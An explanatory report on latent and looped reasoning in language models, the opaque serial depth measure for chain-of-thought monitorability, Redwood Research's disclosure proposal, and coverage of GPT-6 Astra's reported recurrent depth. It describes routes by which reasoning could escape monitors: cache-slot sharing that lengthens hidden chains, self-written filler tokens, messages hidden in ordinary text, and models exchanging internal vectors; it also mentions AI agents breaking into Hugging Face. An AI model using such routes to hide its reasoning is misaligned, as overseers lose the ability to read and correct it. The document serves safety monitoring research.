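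The GSM8K training set may also make latent methods look better than they are. It contains about 385,000 problems, most of them machine-written variations, and over half share just 100 structures. When Yerram and colleagues held some structures out of training and tested on them, CODI solved 27.1 percent of the three-step problems and 13.8 percent of the four-step ones. C-MTP solved 42.9 and 24.0 percent.

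### Letting the model choose the number of thoughts

Coconut and CODI use the same number of thoughts for every question, while *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. At each step, the model outputs a probability of stopping. If it continues, it draws the next thought at random from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread it computes, so the same question can lead to different chains.

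Training scores each chain with

reward = answer quality × exp(−0.03 × T)

where T is the number of thoughts. Each extra thought lowers the reward by about 3 percent unless it improves the answer. The training method, a generative flow network, teaches the model to produce chains in proportion to their reward, where ordinary reinforcement learning would push it toward the single best one. This preserves several good routes to an answer.

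On GSM8K problems, Latent Thought Flow scored 37.1 percent at 1 billion parameters, 48.3 at 3 billion and 53.1 at 8 billion, using an average of about 3.4 thoughts at each size. Zou and colleagues report that it beats written reasoning at every size, but their written baseline is a model prompted to reason and not trained on the task. At 3 billion parameters, that baseline scored 17.1 percent, while the fine-tuned written reasoning in the LOTUS comparison scored 71.5, about 23 points above Latent Thought Flow.

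The latent baselines are hard to trust too. At 1 billion parameters, CODI scored 13.3 percent in this study, 52.7 in the LOTUS comparison and 53.0 in Yerram and colleagues' tests. Coconut's published scores at that size are 20.5, 33.2 and 45.3. Zou and colleagues gave every method the same training budget, which may have left some undertrained. These differences between laboratories are larger than most of the gains reported for new methods, so comparisons within one study that include a fine-tuned written chain-of-thought baseline deserve the most weight.

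Latent reasoning still does poorly on harder problems with this method. With a single thought per question, it scored 16.2 percent on MATH with a 3-billion-parameter model and 17.3 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### LOTUS: padding, looping and latent steps together

LOTUS ("looped transformers with parallel supervision on latents") combines the three mechanisms. It adds empty positions, as pause tokens do, runs the network over them repeatedly, as a looped transformer does, and feeds its internal vectors back as input, as Coconut does.

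Coconut has to finish one thought before it starts the next. LOTUS sets out space for the entire chain in advance and refines all of it at once. The space consists of K blocks of c positions, and each block corresponds to one step of a written solution. For the Llama models, K is 6 and c is 25, which makes 150 positions. To answer a question, the system does the following:

1. The network reads the question once and stores its keys and values.
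2. Every latent position starts from a learned vector. The network runs all its layers over the 150 positions in parallel, with the stored question available through attention.
3. The output vector at each position is added to that position's starting vector, and the sum becomes its input for the next pass. Each position keeps its place in the chain throughout.
4. After R passes (6 in the main experiments), the final vectors stay in place between the question and the answer, and the model writes the answer from them one token at a time.

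In symbols, with E for the starting vectors and h⁽ᵗ⁾ for the vectors after pass t, each pass computes

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = F(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, given the question)

The paper's formula includes an initial pass on E alone before these R refinements. That would make seven passes in all, but the text gives the total as six. The repeated E plays the same role as the original input in Huginn's loop.

The training loss is the sum of a step loss and an answer loss. For the step loss, the model's ordinary output layer predicts a token from each final latent vector, and the target at position j of block i is the j-th token of the i-th written step. Training scores all 150 positions at once. The answer loss is the usual prediction error on the answer.

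The passes compute the vectors jointly, and the answer loss favours combinations that lead to the right answer. This helps the tokens in the chain fit together, even though the step loss treats every position separately. The written steps serve only as training targets. At run time, the model answers from the vectors without converting them into text.

With Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS scored 70.0 percent on GSM8K, within 1.5 points of written reasoning. On three other sets of word problems, it averaged 63.9 percent, compared with 62.1 for written reasoning. When the training solutions used full sentences, LOTUS scored 68.1 percent and written reasoning scored 68.4. The latent phase took 133 milliseconds per question, compared with 339 for writing out bare expressions. With full sentences, the times were 141 and 964 milliseconds.

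LOTUS is faster than writing out a chain of bare expressions, but it uses about 36 times as much computation. The written chain has about 25 tokens, and a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token, for a total of about 150 billion. LOTUS runs the whole network over 150 positions six times, which is equivalent to processing 900 tokens and takes about 5.4 trillion operations. It is faster because it runs only 6 × 28 = 168 layers in sequence, compared with 25 × 28 = 700 for the written chain.

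The experiments also varied the number of passes. The first column of scores comes from a separate model trained for each number of passes. The second comes from a single model trained with six passes and run with fewer or more.

| Passes | Trained with this number | Trained with six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 22.7 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
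| 6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 7 | not tested | 69.3 |

An operator can therefore vary the number of passes, but going beyond the trained number brings no gain, much as with Ouro. The operator can also change the width of the blocks at run time. Going from 1 position per block to 50 raised accuracy from 51.4 to 70.5 percent and added only 30 milliseconds.

LOTUS is good evidence that latent reasoning can perform about as well as written reasoning at 3 billion parameters on short arithmetic problems. LOTUS has not been tested on long solutions, where Yerram and colleagues saw the other methods fail. The number of blocks is fixed before training, and six blocks are enough for 99 percent of GSM8K solutions. For a longer solution, the model has to write out the rest in words. Covering a 547-token solution with one position per token would need several times as many latent positions, and probably more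 passes if each step depends on the one before.

### Why latent reasoning is hard to train

One common explanation is the lack of examples to imitate, since the internet contains a great deal of written reasoning but none in vectors. Coconut supports this strongly, because without staged training it scored no better than direct answering. In LOTUS, removing the step loss lowered the score from 70.0 to 63.3, so the examples matter there as well, although 63.3 was still slightly above CODI with SIM-CoT. In Latent Thought Flow, removing the guidance from written solutions mainly made the chains longer and barely changed average accuracy (59.3 against 59.7 percent). Examples seem to help most when the method is otherwise unstable. The strongest methods still depend on written solutions, which limits them to tasks where people or models can already produce good ones.

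Long gradient paths are another possible cause. To improve the first thought, training has to propagate gradients back through every later thought, and each thought is a full pass through the network. Replacing a 547-token chain in Qwen2.5-1.5B with one thought per token would mean a path of more than 15,000 layers. This would certainly slow training, because the passes have to run in sequence. The effect on accuracy is less certain. LOTUS trains through six full passes without trouble, and it did better with the step loss applied only after the last pass (70.0) than after every pass (68.2), even though applying it after every pass gives a shorter path. A variant that read the vectors through an extra decoder did better with the loss after every pass.

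SIM-CoT found a related problem in Coconut. As the number of latent thoughts grows, their vectors become nearly alike and training collapses. Nearly identical states also made the last loops useless in the early-exit model that Ciccone and colleagues tested. This similarity may matter more than gradient length, because a chain of similar vectors adds depth without adding computation that the answer can use.

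The third explanation is that a vector passes on small errors that writing a token would remove. When a model writes a token, it rounds its internal state to one entry in a fixed vocabulary, which also gives the next step a familiar input. Yerram and colleagues found that C-MTP's arithmetic became less reliable toward the end of a chain, and that errors spread when a thought boundary cut through an expression. On CommonsenseQA, where exact tokens matter less, packing more tokens into each thought did little harm. But C-MTP samples tokens at every step, so it still has the rounding that a vector chain lacks. Its errors arise mainly because it trains on correct earlier steps but then has to continue from its own mistakes, which affects written reasoning too.

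Written reasoning also lets a developer sample many solutions and reinforce or select the good ones, while Coconut always produces the same thoughts for the same question. Latent Thought Flow restores randomness, but drawing ten chains per question instead of one raised its GSM8K score only from 37.1 to 38.7. The error explanation is plausible but has the least direct evidence of the three, because no study here compared the same chain with and without rounding.

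### How latent steps would appear in a token count

A provider could count latent steps in several ways, and the totals differ greatly. The counts in the table are for GSM8K problems and exclude the markers and the answer. The unit in the last column is one full run of the network at one position, which is the computation needed to produce one written token.

| Method | Tokens of text | Positions | Extra passes in sequence | Units of work |
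|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain, 25 tokens | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Six pause tokens in the prompt | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Coconut, six thoughts | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LOTUS, 150 positions and six passes | 0 | 150 | 6 | 900 |

Research papers already mix these conventions. Hao and colleagues report 8.2 tokens for Coconut on GSM8K, counting the 2.2 tokens of a direct answer plus six thoughts. They report 2.2 for the version with six pause tokens, although the network computes at as many positions as Coconut does. Zou and colleagues count each thought as one step and compare it with a written token, arguing that both take about the same computation. This comparison is right for a method like Coconut, which runs one position per pass.

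If a provider counted each of Coconut's thoughts as an output token, token counts would still track computation, and a cap would limit latent reasoning as it limits written reasoning. LOTUS runs 150 positions through 6 passes, which is work equal to 900 tokens, but the provider would count only 150 tokens if it counted positions, or 6 if it counted passes. Timing wouldn't measure the work either, since LOTUS takes almost as long with 6 positions as with 300.

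## Opaque serial depth: measuring the computation between readable tokens

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through a step people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the measure in March 2026 with safety monitoring in mind, because reading a model's chain of thought reveals less if the model can do long reasoning elsewhere. It doesn't rely on token counts, which don't include extra loops, or on response times, which don't reflect work done in parallel. For an output-token cap, it measures how much serial reasoning a model can do between one counted token and the next.

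### The definition

Counting layers is the obvious way to measure depth, but it is unclear what makes a layer. An attention layer takes more steps in sequence than a plain matrix multiplication, and normalisation may or may not count separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by borrowing circuit depth from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations called gates, and they allow two kinds:

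- operations that combine two numbers and can be regrouped freely, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger
- functions of a single number, such as the activation functions inside a network

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network f is the smallest depth of any circuit C that computes the same function:

depth(f) = min over C of (length of the longest path in C)

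The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that limit, a shallow circuit could look up every answer in an enormous table.

To measure a whole response, they join one copy of the network per output token into a single large circuit and mark some points in it as readable, always including the input and output. For each readable point, they find the depth of the circuit that computes it from the nearest earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. When Llama 2 70B writes 500 tokens, the whole chain can be 40,000 layers long, but every token is readable, so the opaque depth is only the depth of one 80-layer pass.

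### A small example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four numbers each, and outputs one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step.

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights (1 step) and applies an activation function (1 step). That makes 2.
2. Each number in the second hidden layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the activation function (1 step). That makes 4.
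3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps). That makes 3.

The total is 9. The second hidden layer takes in four numbers and returns four, so it could run in a loop. Three loops would give a depth of 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 = 17 with the same weights. Widening both hidden layers to eight numbers would quadruple the weights between them, but each sum would need only one more step, for a total of 11. Depth grows linearly with the number of loops but only logarithmically with width.

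### Bounds for the Gemma 3 models

Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The smallest has 26 layers, and 22 of them read only a window of 512 tokens. Each of those 22 contributes a depth of 169:

- 71 for attention
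- 28 for the feed-forward part
- 68 for four normalisation steps
- 2 for adding results back to the main vector

The other four layers read the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens and contribute 181 each. The layers sum to 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442, and the input and output stages add 48, for a total of 4,490.

The team also released a program that calculates this depth automatically. It starts at a readable point and works backwards through the network's operations, adding up the depth along the deepest branch until it reaches another readable point. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up.

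| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's bounds are about 28 percent higher because it misses shortcuts that a person would spot. But it runs in seconds and needs only the model's architecture, so a developer could use it before training. The bound follows the number of layers closely and barely depends on the length of the text. For the 1B model, going from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens adds 40 to the bound.

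### Why shallow models need written steps

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class defined by fixed-depth circuits, if it answers directly. The same limit applies to such a transformer with pause tokens. If it writes out a number of steps proportional to the input length, it can solve every regular language, meaning every problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve by reading the input once. One example is tracking the order of five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. This problem lies outside AC⁰, and theorists conjecture that it also lies outside the larger class TC⁰.

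Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer repeating the same layers about log₂ n times can recognize any regular language on inputs of length n. It can also tell whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either.

Combining the cup rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds for 1,000 rearrangements. A model that wrote down the order after each rearrangement would need 1,000 written steps. On problems like this, a few extra loops could replace a long chain of thought. No similar shortcut is known for repeatedly squaring a number, one of the tasks Li and colleagues used, so the number of loops would have to grow roughly as fast as the number of written steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a third case, planning a sequence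 of actions when outcomes are uncertain. Theorists widely believe that shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general, which suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

These theorems describe how requirements grow with input length, so they can't establish whether a particular model with a depth of 4,490 could make a specific plan.

### Which steps count as readable

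The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition, and they suggest two ways to decide.

One way to check whether a reasoning step is readable is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone. For example, researchers can add a hint to some prompts and ask the reader to identify those prompts from the reasoning. A stricter test is to search for prompts that let the model keep solving a task while its reasoning gets past a monitor.

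The other is to look at how the model was trained. Learning to predict human text pushes a model to use words in their usual sense, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever wording helps solve the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the reasoning of current models to be mostly readable, but say that much more reinforcement learning could change this. A developer could test for this by replacing a model's reasoning with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on something other than the plain meaning, although unfamiliar wording alone can also lower its score.

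### Depth in other architectures

The table shows how opaque depth grows in several designs, where L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent thoughts. It omits constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent links between tokens | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) |
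| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | the depth of one pass |
| Persistent memory of internal vectors | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

Unlike a looped transformer, the networks in the second row pass a vector from each token to the next, so a chain can run sideways through all the tokens as well as up through the layers. The two lengths add instead of multiplying because the chain never returns to a lower layer. In a latent chain of thought, the lengths multiply because the chain returns to the bottom layer after each thought.

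Text diffusion models draft a whole text at once and revise it over several passes. If each draft counts as readable, the opaque computation between drafts is only one pass long, though a reader may still struggle to tell why one draft gives the answer 8 and the next gives 7. Persistent memory puts no such limit on opaque computation, because a model can read stored vectors, process them and store the result again over any number of sessions.

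Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as evidence that such models are shallower than dense ones. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and read 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and read 128,000. Still, experts run in parallel, so a designer can add many of them without adding depth.

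### Redwood Research's version

The AI safety group Redwood Research published a more specific version in September 2026, with stricter rules for what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues call it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". For a step to count as readable, it has to meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people understand, including code and images.
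- The output contains only tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it uses those tokens to stand for something else, such as its own internal vectors.

The definition also requires that training not send gradients back through the step, because that would adjust its content directly to suit later layers. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the text garbled. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training, but reasoning nobody can follow may still count as readable.

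| Type of step | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning after reinforcement learning | Probably readable for now | Readable |
| Drafts of a diffusion model that passes on only tokens | Readable | Readable |
| A weighted mixture of several possible tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Coconut's continuous thoughts | Depends on training | Not readable |

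The Redwood version also allows more powerful gates. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Together with a design that runs most normalisation alongside other calculations, this brings the bound for Gemma 3 1B down from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer that attends to its whole context, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, rounding each logarithm up:

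NLS depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here d is the width of the vectors and S the length of the text. With 4,096 tokens of text, Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with a depth of 81 each, for a total of 6,480. In a looped transformer, the depth of the shared block is multiplied by the loop count. Huginn's layers also have a depth of about 81 each, so its total is roughly 650 with one loop, 10,700 with 32 and 21,000 with 64. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with ordinary written reasoning above 17,000.

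In Redwood Research's data, the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of their active parameters. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and developers follow the usual scaling recipe, depth would double every three to four years. An operator can double a looped model's depth at once by doubling its loop count.

### The proposal for disclosure

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to do three things:

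- **Report depth.** Companies would publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their general-purpose models, with checks by outside evaluators. The reports would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier.
- **Share evidence on monitoring.** They would test whether their models can learn to reason without showing it in the chain of thought. Outside experts would review the full results and run tests of their own, perhaps every six months.
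- **Publish a policy.** It would say which architectures could hide much more reasoning, what evidence would show that they don't, and how the company weighs performance against the ability to monitor its models.

Outside evaluators could check a company's reported depth without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. Companies would calculate the depth of open models by the same method and report their own models' depth as a multiple of that figure, which would make it harder to look good by choosing a favourable calculation.

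Companies already make informal claims about depth. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The proposal would give such claims a published method and an outside check. It would show how deep a model can go, but not how many loops it used on a particular request.

### How shared cache entries can lengthen the chain

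A low loop count limits opaque depth only if information can't travel from a late loop at one token to an early loop at the next. This condition holds when each loop has its own KV cache entries, because loop 1 then reads only what loop 1 wrote for earlier tokens. But separate entries take a lot of memory, so designers have a reason to share them across loops.

Geiping and colleagues tried one form of sharing in Huginn. Each token gets a fixed number of slots, which the loops reuse in rotation. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the model finishes a token, that token's slots hold only entries from the last few loops, so loop 1 at the next token reads one of those entries.

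In a model with four loops and two slots per token, loops 1 and 3 use the first slot, and loops 2 and 4 use the second.

1. At token 1, loop 3 overwrites the first slot. Its entry contains the results of the two loops before it.
2. At token 2, loop 1 reads that entry, so its own result is already the third link in a chain. Loop 4 then produces the sixth.
3. At token 3, loop 1 reads what loop 3 stored at token 2, which had four links behind it. Loop 1 therefore produces the fifth link, and loop 4 the eighth.

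The table gives the length of the longest chain, in loops, at each point.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loop 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Loop 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Loop 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

All three columns would read 1, 2, 3, 4 with separate entries. With two slots, each new token adds two loops to the chain, which reaches 202 loops by token 100 even though no token gets more than four.

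For Huginn with 32 loops and four slots, loop 1 reads an entry from loop 29, so each token adds 28 loops, or 112 layers, to the chain. Over 500 tokens, the chain could reach about 56,000 layers. That is close to the 66,000 layers available through written tokens, but the information travels as thousands of numbers in the cache and never has to become text. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens when loops share cache slots this way.

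A design is affected if an early loop can read something that a later loop produced for an earlier token:

- **Separate entries for each loop:** not affected. LoopCoder-v2 also escapes, because each loop takes its input from the loop before it at the previous token, so the chain only moves up.
- **Reused slots:** affected whenever there are more loops than slots.
- **One entry for all loops:** affected if later loops overwrite the entry, but not if only the first loop writes it.
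- **Early stopping:** Huginn can read the deepest entry available for each earlier token. This opens the path if loop 1 reads those entries too. If the model uses them only to replace entries that are missing, it doesn't.
- **Warm starts:** affected without any cache sharing. Huginn can start a token from the final state of the previous one instead of from random numbers, so each token could add all 32 loops.

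When the network reads a prompt in parallel, all positions run loop 1 at the same time and can read only entries from loop 1. In Huginn's scheme, the long path should therefore be available only while the model generates tokens one at a time. A limit on generated tokens still limits the chain, but the tokens can be anything. Filler dots ordinarily can't lengthen a serial chain, but in this design, dots that the model writes itself could.

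A model may not use the path even if it is available. Huginn had no practice using it, because Geiping and colleagues added cache sharing after training. Reinforcement learning on text generated with shared slots could reward a model for using the path, but none of the experiments on Huginn tested this.

### Depth that a model doesn't use

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on what a model could do. The failed version of Huginn that learned to ignore its incoming state would still have a calculated depth more than ten times as large at 32 loops as at one. Ouro is twice as deep at eight loops as at four but performs worse.

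Some of the depth may also come from trivial calculations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't contribute much reasoning. Redwood Research calls counting these steps a flaw in its definition and notes that without them the longest remaining path would be 25 percent shorter.

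Tests of what models can do without written reasoning give a lower limit to compare with the upper limit from opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ran models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 got about half the answers right on questions that take people roughly three minutes, and the length of task that models get right half the time has doubled about every year since 2019. Depth in open models has grown far more slowly, so most of this progress probably came from better use of each layer and from larger models rather than from longer chains of serial computation, and a cap on depth would have done little to stop it.

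### Parallel work and unreadable text

Depth also leaves out nearly all parallel work. Pause tokens in a prompt and wider blocks in LOTUS can raise accuracy while barely changing depth.

Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total number of operations that one or more models can perform without passing through readable text. This would detect a group of models that exchange internal vectors, which could do far more hidden computation than one model while adding little depth. It would be poor at distinguishing an ordinary model from a deeply looped one, because even an ordinary model does a great deal of computation to read a long context.

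The largest uncertainty is whether written tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to do it. If Llama 2 70B's written reasoning no longer counted as readable, the model's opaque depth over 500 tokens would rise from 80 layers to 40,000, even though its computation would be the same.

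## GPT-6 Astra: recurrent depth in a deployed model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that the model uses recurrent depth, which means it loops layers within one forward pass. Most publicly described looped models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. If the report is right, Astra is the first looped model among the most capable systems, and OpenAI has published very little about how the loop works.

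### What is reported, what OpenAI has said and what others infer

Efrati's source was a person with knowledge of Astra's development. By this account, the technique resembles the one in Huginn. It improved Astra's performance, but it also means that Astra and similar models will reveal less of their reasoning in text. OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning readable, and the effect on Astra itself was not necessarily significant. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might take the technique much further.

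Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that readable reasoning was becoming a less reliable safety tool, for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture. Another OpenAI researcher, Micah Carroll, said it was false that the company uses "neuralese", the field's nickname for long reasoning in internal vectors.

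Neither reply states outright that Astra loops. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, came closer, reporting that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture, which implies that OpenAI does use it. Kahn describes the loop as covering only part of the network. Raschka still considers looping unconfirmed, though highly likely, and notes that Pachocki's sentence would be equally true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention looping.

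Any more specific claim is inference, because OpenAI has not published the number of loops or said which layers loop, whether the count varies from token to token, or whether the loops share cache entries. Some researchers guess three or four loops, assuming the stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 without loops and at most twice as deep with them.

Developers of open models do publish such details. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that Raschka describes, runs a stack of 22 layers twice for every token. Its developers reported that a third pass brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. They also tried sharing the KV cache between the two passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate entries.

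### What a factor of two allows

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count either, so the statement doesn't give an absolute depth. If GPT-4 has 120 layers, an unofficial figure used here for illustration, "within a factor of two" means between 60 and 240 sequential layers for each token.

| Design | Layers in sequence per token | Between 60 and 240? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, 22 layers run twice | 44 | No, shallower |
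| Huginn at 32 loops | 132 | Yes |
| Ouro 2.6B, 48 layers run four times | 192 | Yes |
| 120 layers run twice | 240 | Yes |
| Huginn at 64 loops | 260 | No, slightly deeper |
| 120 layers run eight times | 960 | No |

The statement therefore limits depth but not the number of loops. A model with a small shared block could loop 32 times and still satisfy it, while a 120-layer model that looped its whole stack three times would not. The statement rules out the designs that safety researchers fear most, in which a model runs the equivalent of tens or hundreds of full passes before it writes a token. It does not show how much computation the model performs, because a wide model can perform many more operations than a narrow one of the same depth.

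Pachocki's sentence can be read in two ways that make it weaker. He may have meant the depth of a single forward pass. If Astra's loops reused cache slots in the way Geiping and colleagues tried in Huginn, hidden chains could continue from token to token, and the depth of one pass would not measure their full length. He also spoke of "present" models, so he made no promise about the next release.

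Taken at face value, Pachocki's reply is reassuring, and several critics said so. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but after the reply he wrote that the change seemed to be only a minor increase in hidden depth. The argument is that running a 60-layer block twice gives a chain as long as 120 separate layers, with fewer distinct transformations, and developers had been adding layers for years without causing alarm.

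### Who can raise the depth later

Making an ordinary model deeper means adding layers and usually retraining it. Because Astra is a looped model, OpenAI may need to change only the number of times the loop runs.

How much this matters depends on how OpenAI trained Astra, which outsiders can't see. If it was trained with three or four loops, running it at eight would probably make it worse, as happened with Ouro, until it had further training. If it was trained over a wide range of loop counts and is limited to fewer in deployment, OpenAI could raise that limit at any time. Pachocki's statement is compatible with both possibilities.

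Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called Astra's reported architecture possibly the worst single development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the looping seemed limited and that the model still needed written reasoning, but he worried that developers would next scale up the hidden part until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. Greenblatt had helped investigate the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and he said the investigation had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

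His colleague Buck Shlegeris warned that if OpenAI pushes the technique further, it will be able to increase recurrence massively. Alex Mallen, also at Redwood, expects that once models have learned to think in concepts that people don't share, returning to readable reasoning would greatly reduce their performance. He also thought it had become harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI was being safe. Several of the experts Kahn consulted had few objections to Astra itself but feared that other companies would copy the method and go further.

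The experiments on open models are somewhat reassuring, because most of the gain came from the first few loops. A company that raised the number of loops to 50 today would most likely get a slower model without better answers. But laboratories are working on training methods that could make more loops useful, so this limit can't be relied on for the next few years.

Researchers at OpenAI share much of the fear. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring there, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trains a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the current era, and that he would like laboratories to commit to never doing it. He doesn't think Astra is that model. *Chain of thought monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who are now in dispute, all signed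 on to this view as co-authors.

Customers could not easily detect a change in the loop count. For the same text, a higher count would not change the number of tokens billed. It might slow responses, but server load and hardware also affect speed. Customers can choose a reasoning level from low to max, but OpenAI has not said whether the level affects the loop count as well as the length of the written reasoning. Willison, a programmer who tested the model at launch, found that it does not accept a setting of "none". The disclosure scheme that Sheffield and colleagues and others at Redwood Research support would cover an increase in the maximum depth. OpenAI has said that it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit, but has not specified the limit.

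### What Astra can do without writing anything down

The best-known measurement comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute gave models competition mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes.

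That is an 8.6-fold increase from one model to the next. Redwood Research had found that such horizons doubled about once a year, and at that pace the same increase would take about three years. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes on Redwood's broader set of tasks.

The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. It also said that testing time was short and that it could not complete tests of the model working as an agent.

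*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a second estimate of the model's time horizon without chain of thought (CoT), using 37 of the benchmarks from *Think Fast*. The researchers set the reasoning level to low, told the model to answer at once, and checked that the API reported zero reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, so too few hard questions remained to show the limit of its ability. A direct fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty range.

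To get a usable number, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate then fell to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which scores could no longer vary gave 9 minutes. The team's guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that the upper end of the range follows almost entirely from the assumed failures, and that the data support only "somewhere above 8 minutes". That seems right, so the second estimate confirms that there was a large jump but not how large it was.

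The individual scores, in percent, are more informative than the average.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 44 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

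Astra improved enormously on some tasks and little on others, and it still can't solve most of the grid puzzles, where each entry constrains the rest. A single time horizon in minutes doesn't show this variation. People spend half an hour on a competition problem partly because finding the right idea takes time, and a model that recalls the idea can skip most of the work. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to how many serial steps the model performs.

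Filler tokens had almost no average effect on earlier models in *Think Fast*, but they helped Astra with mathematics. Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt, and none to the output, raised its competition mathematics score from 77.1 to 89.5 percent. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, even ten such tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

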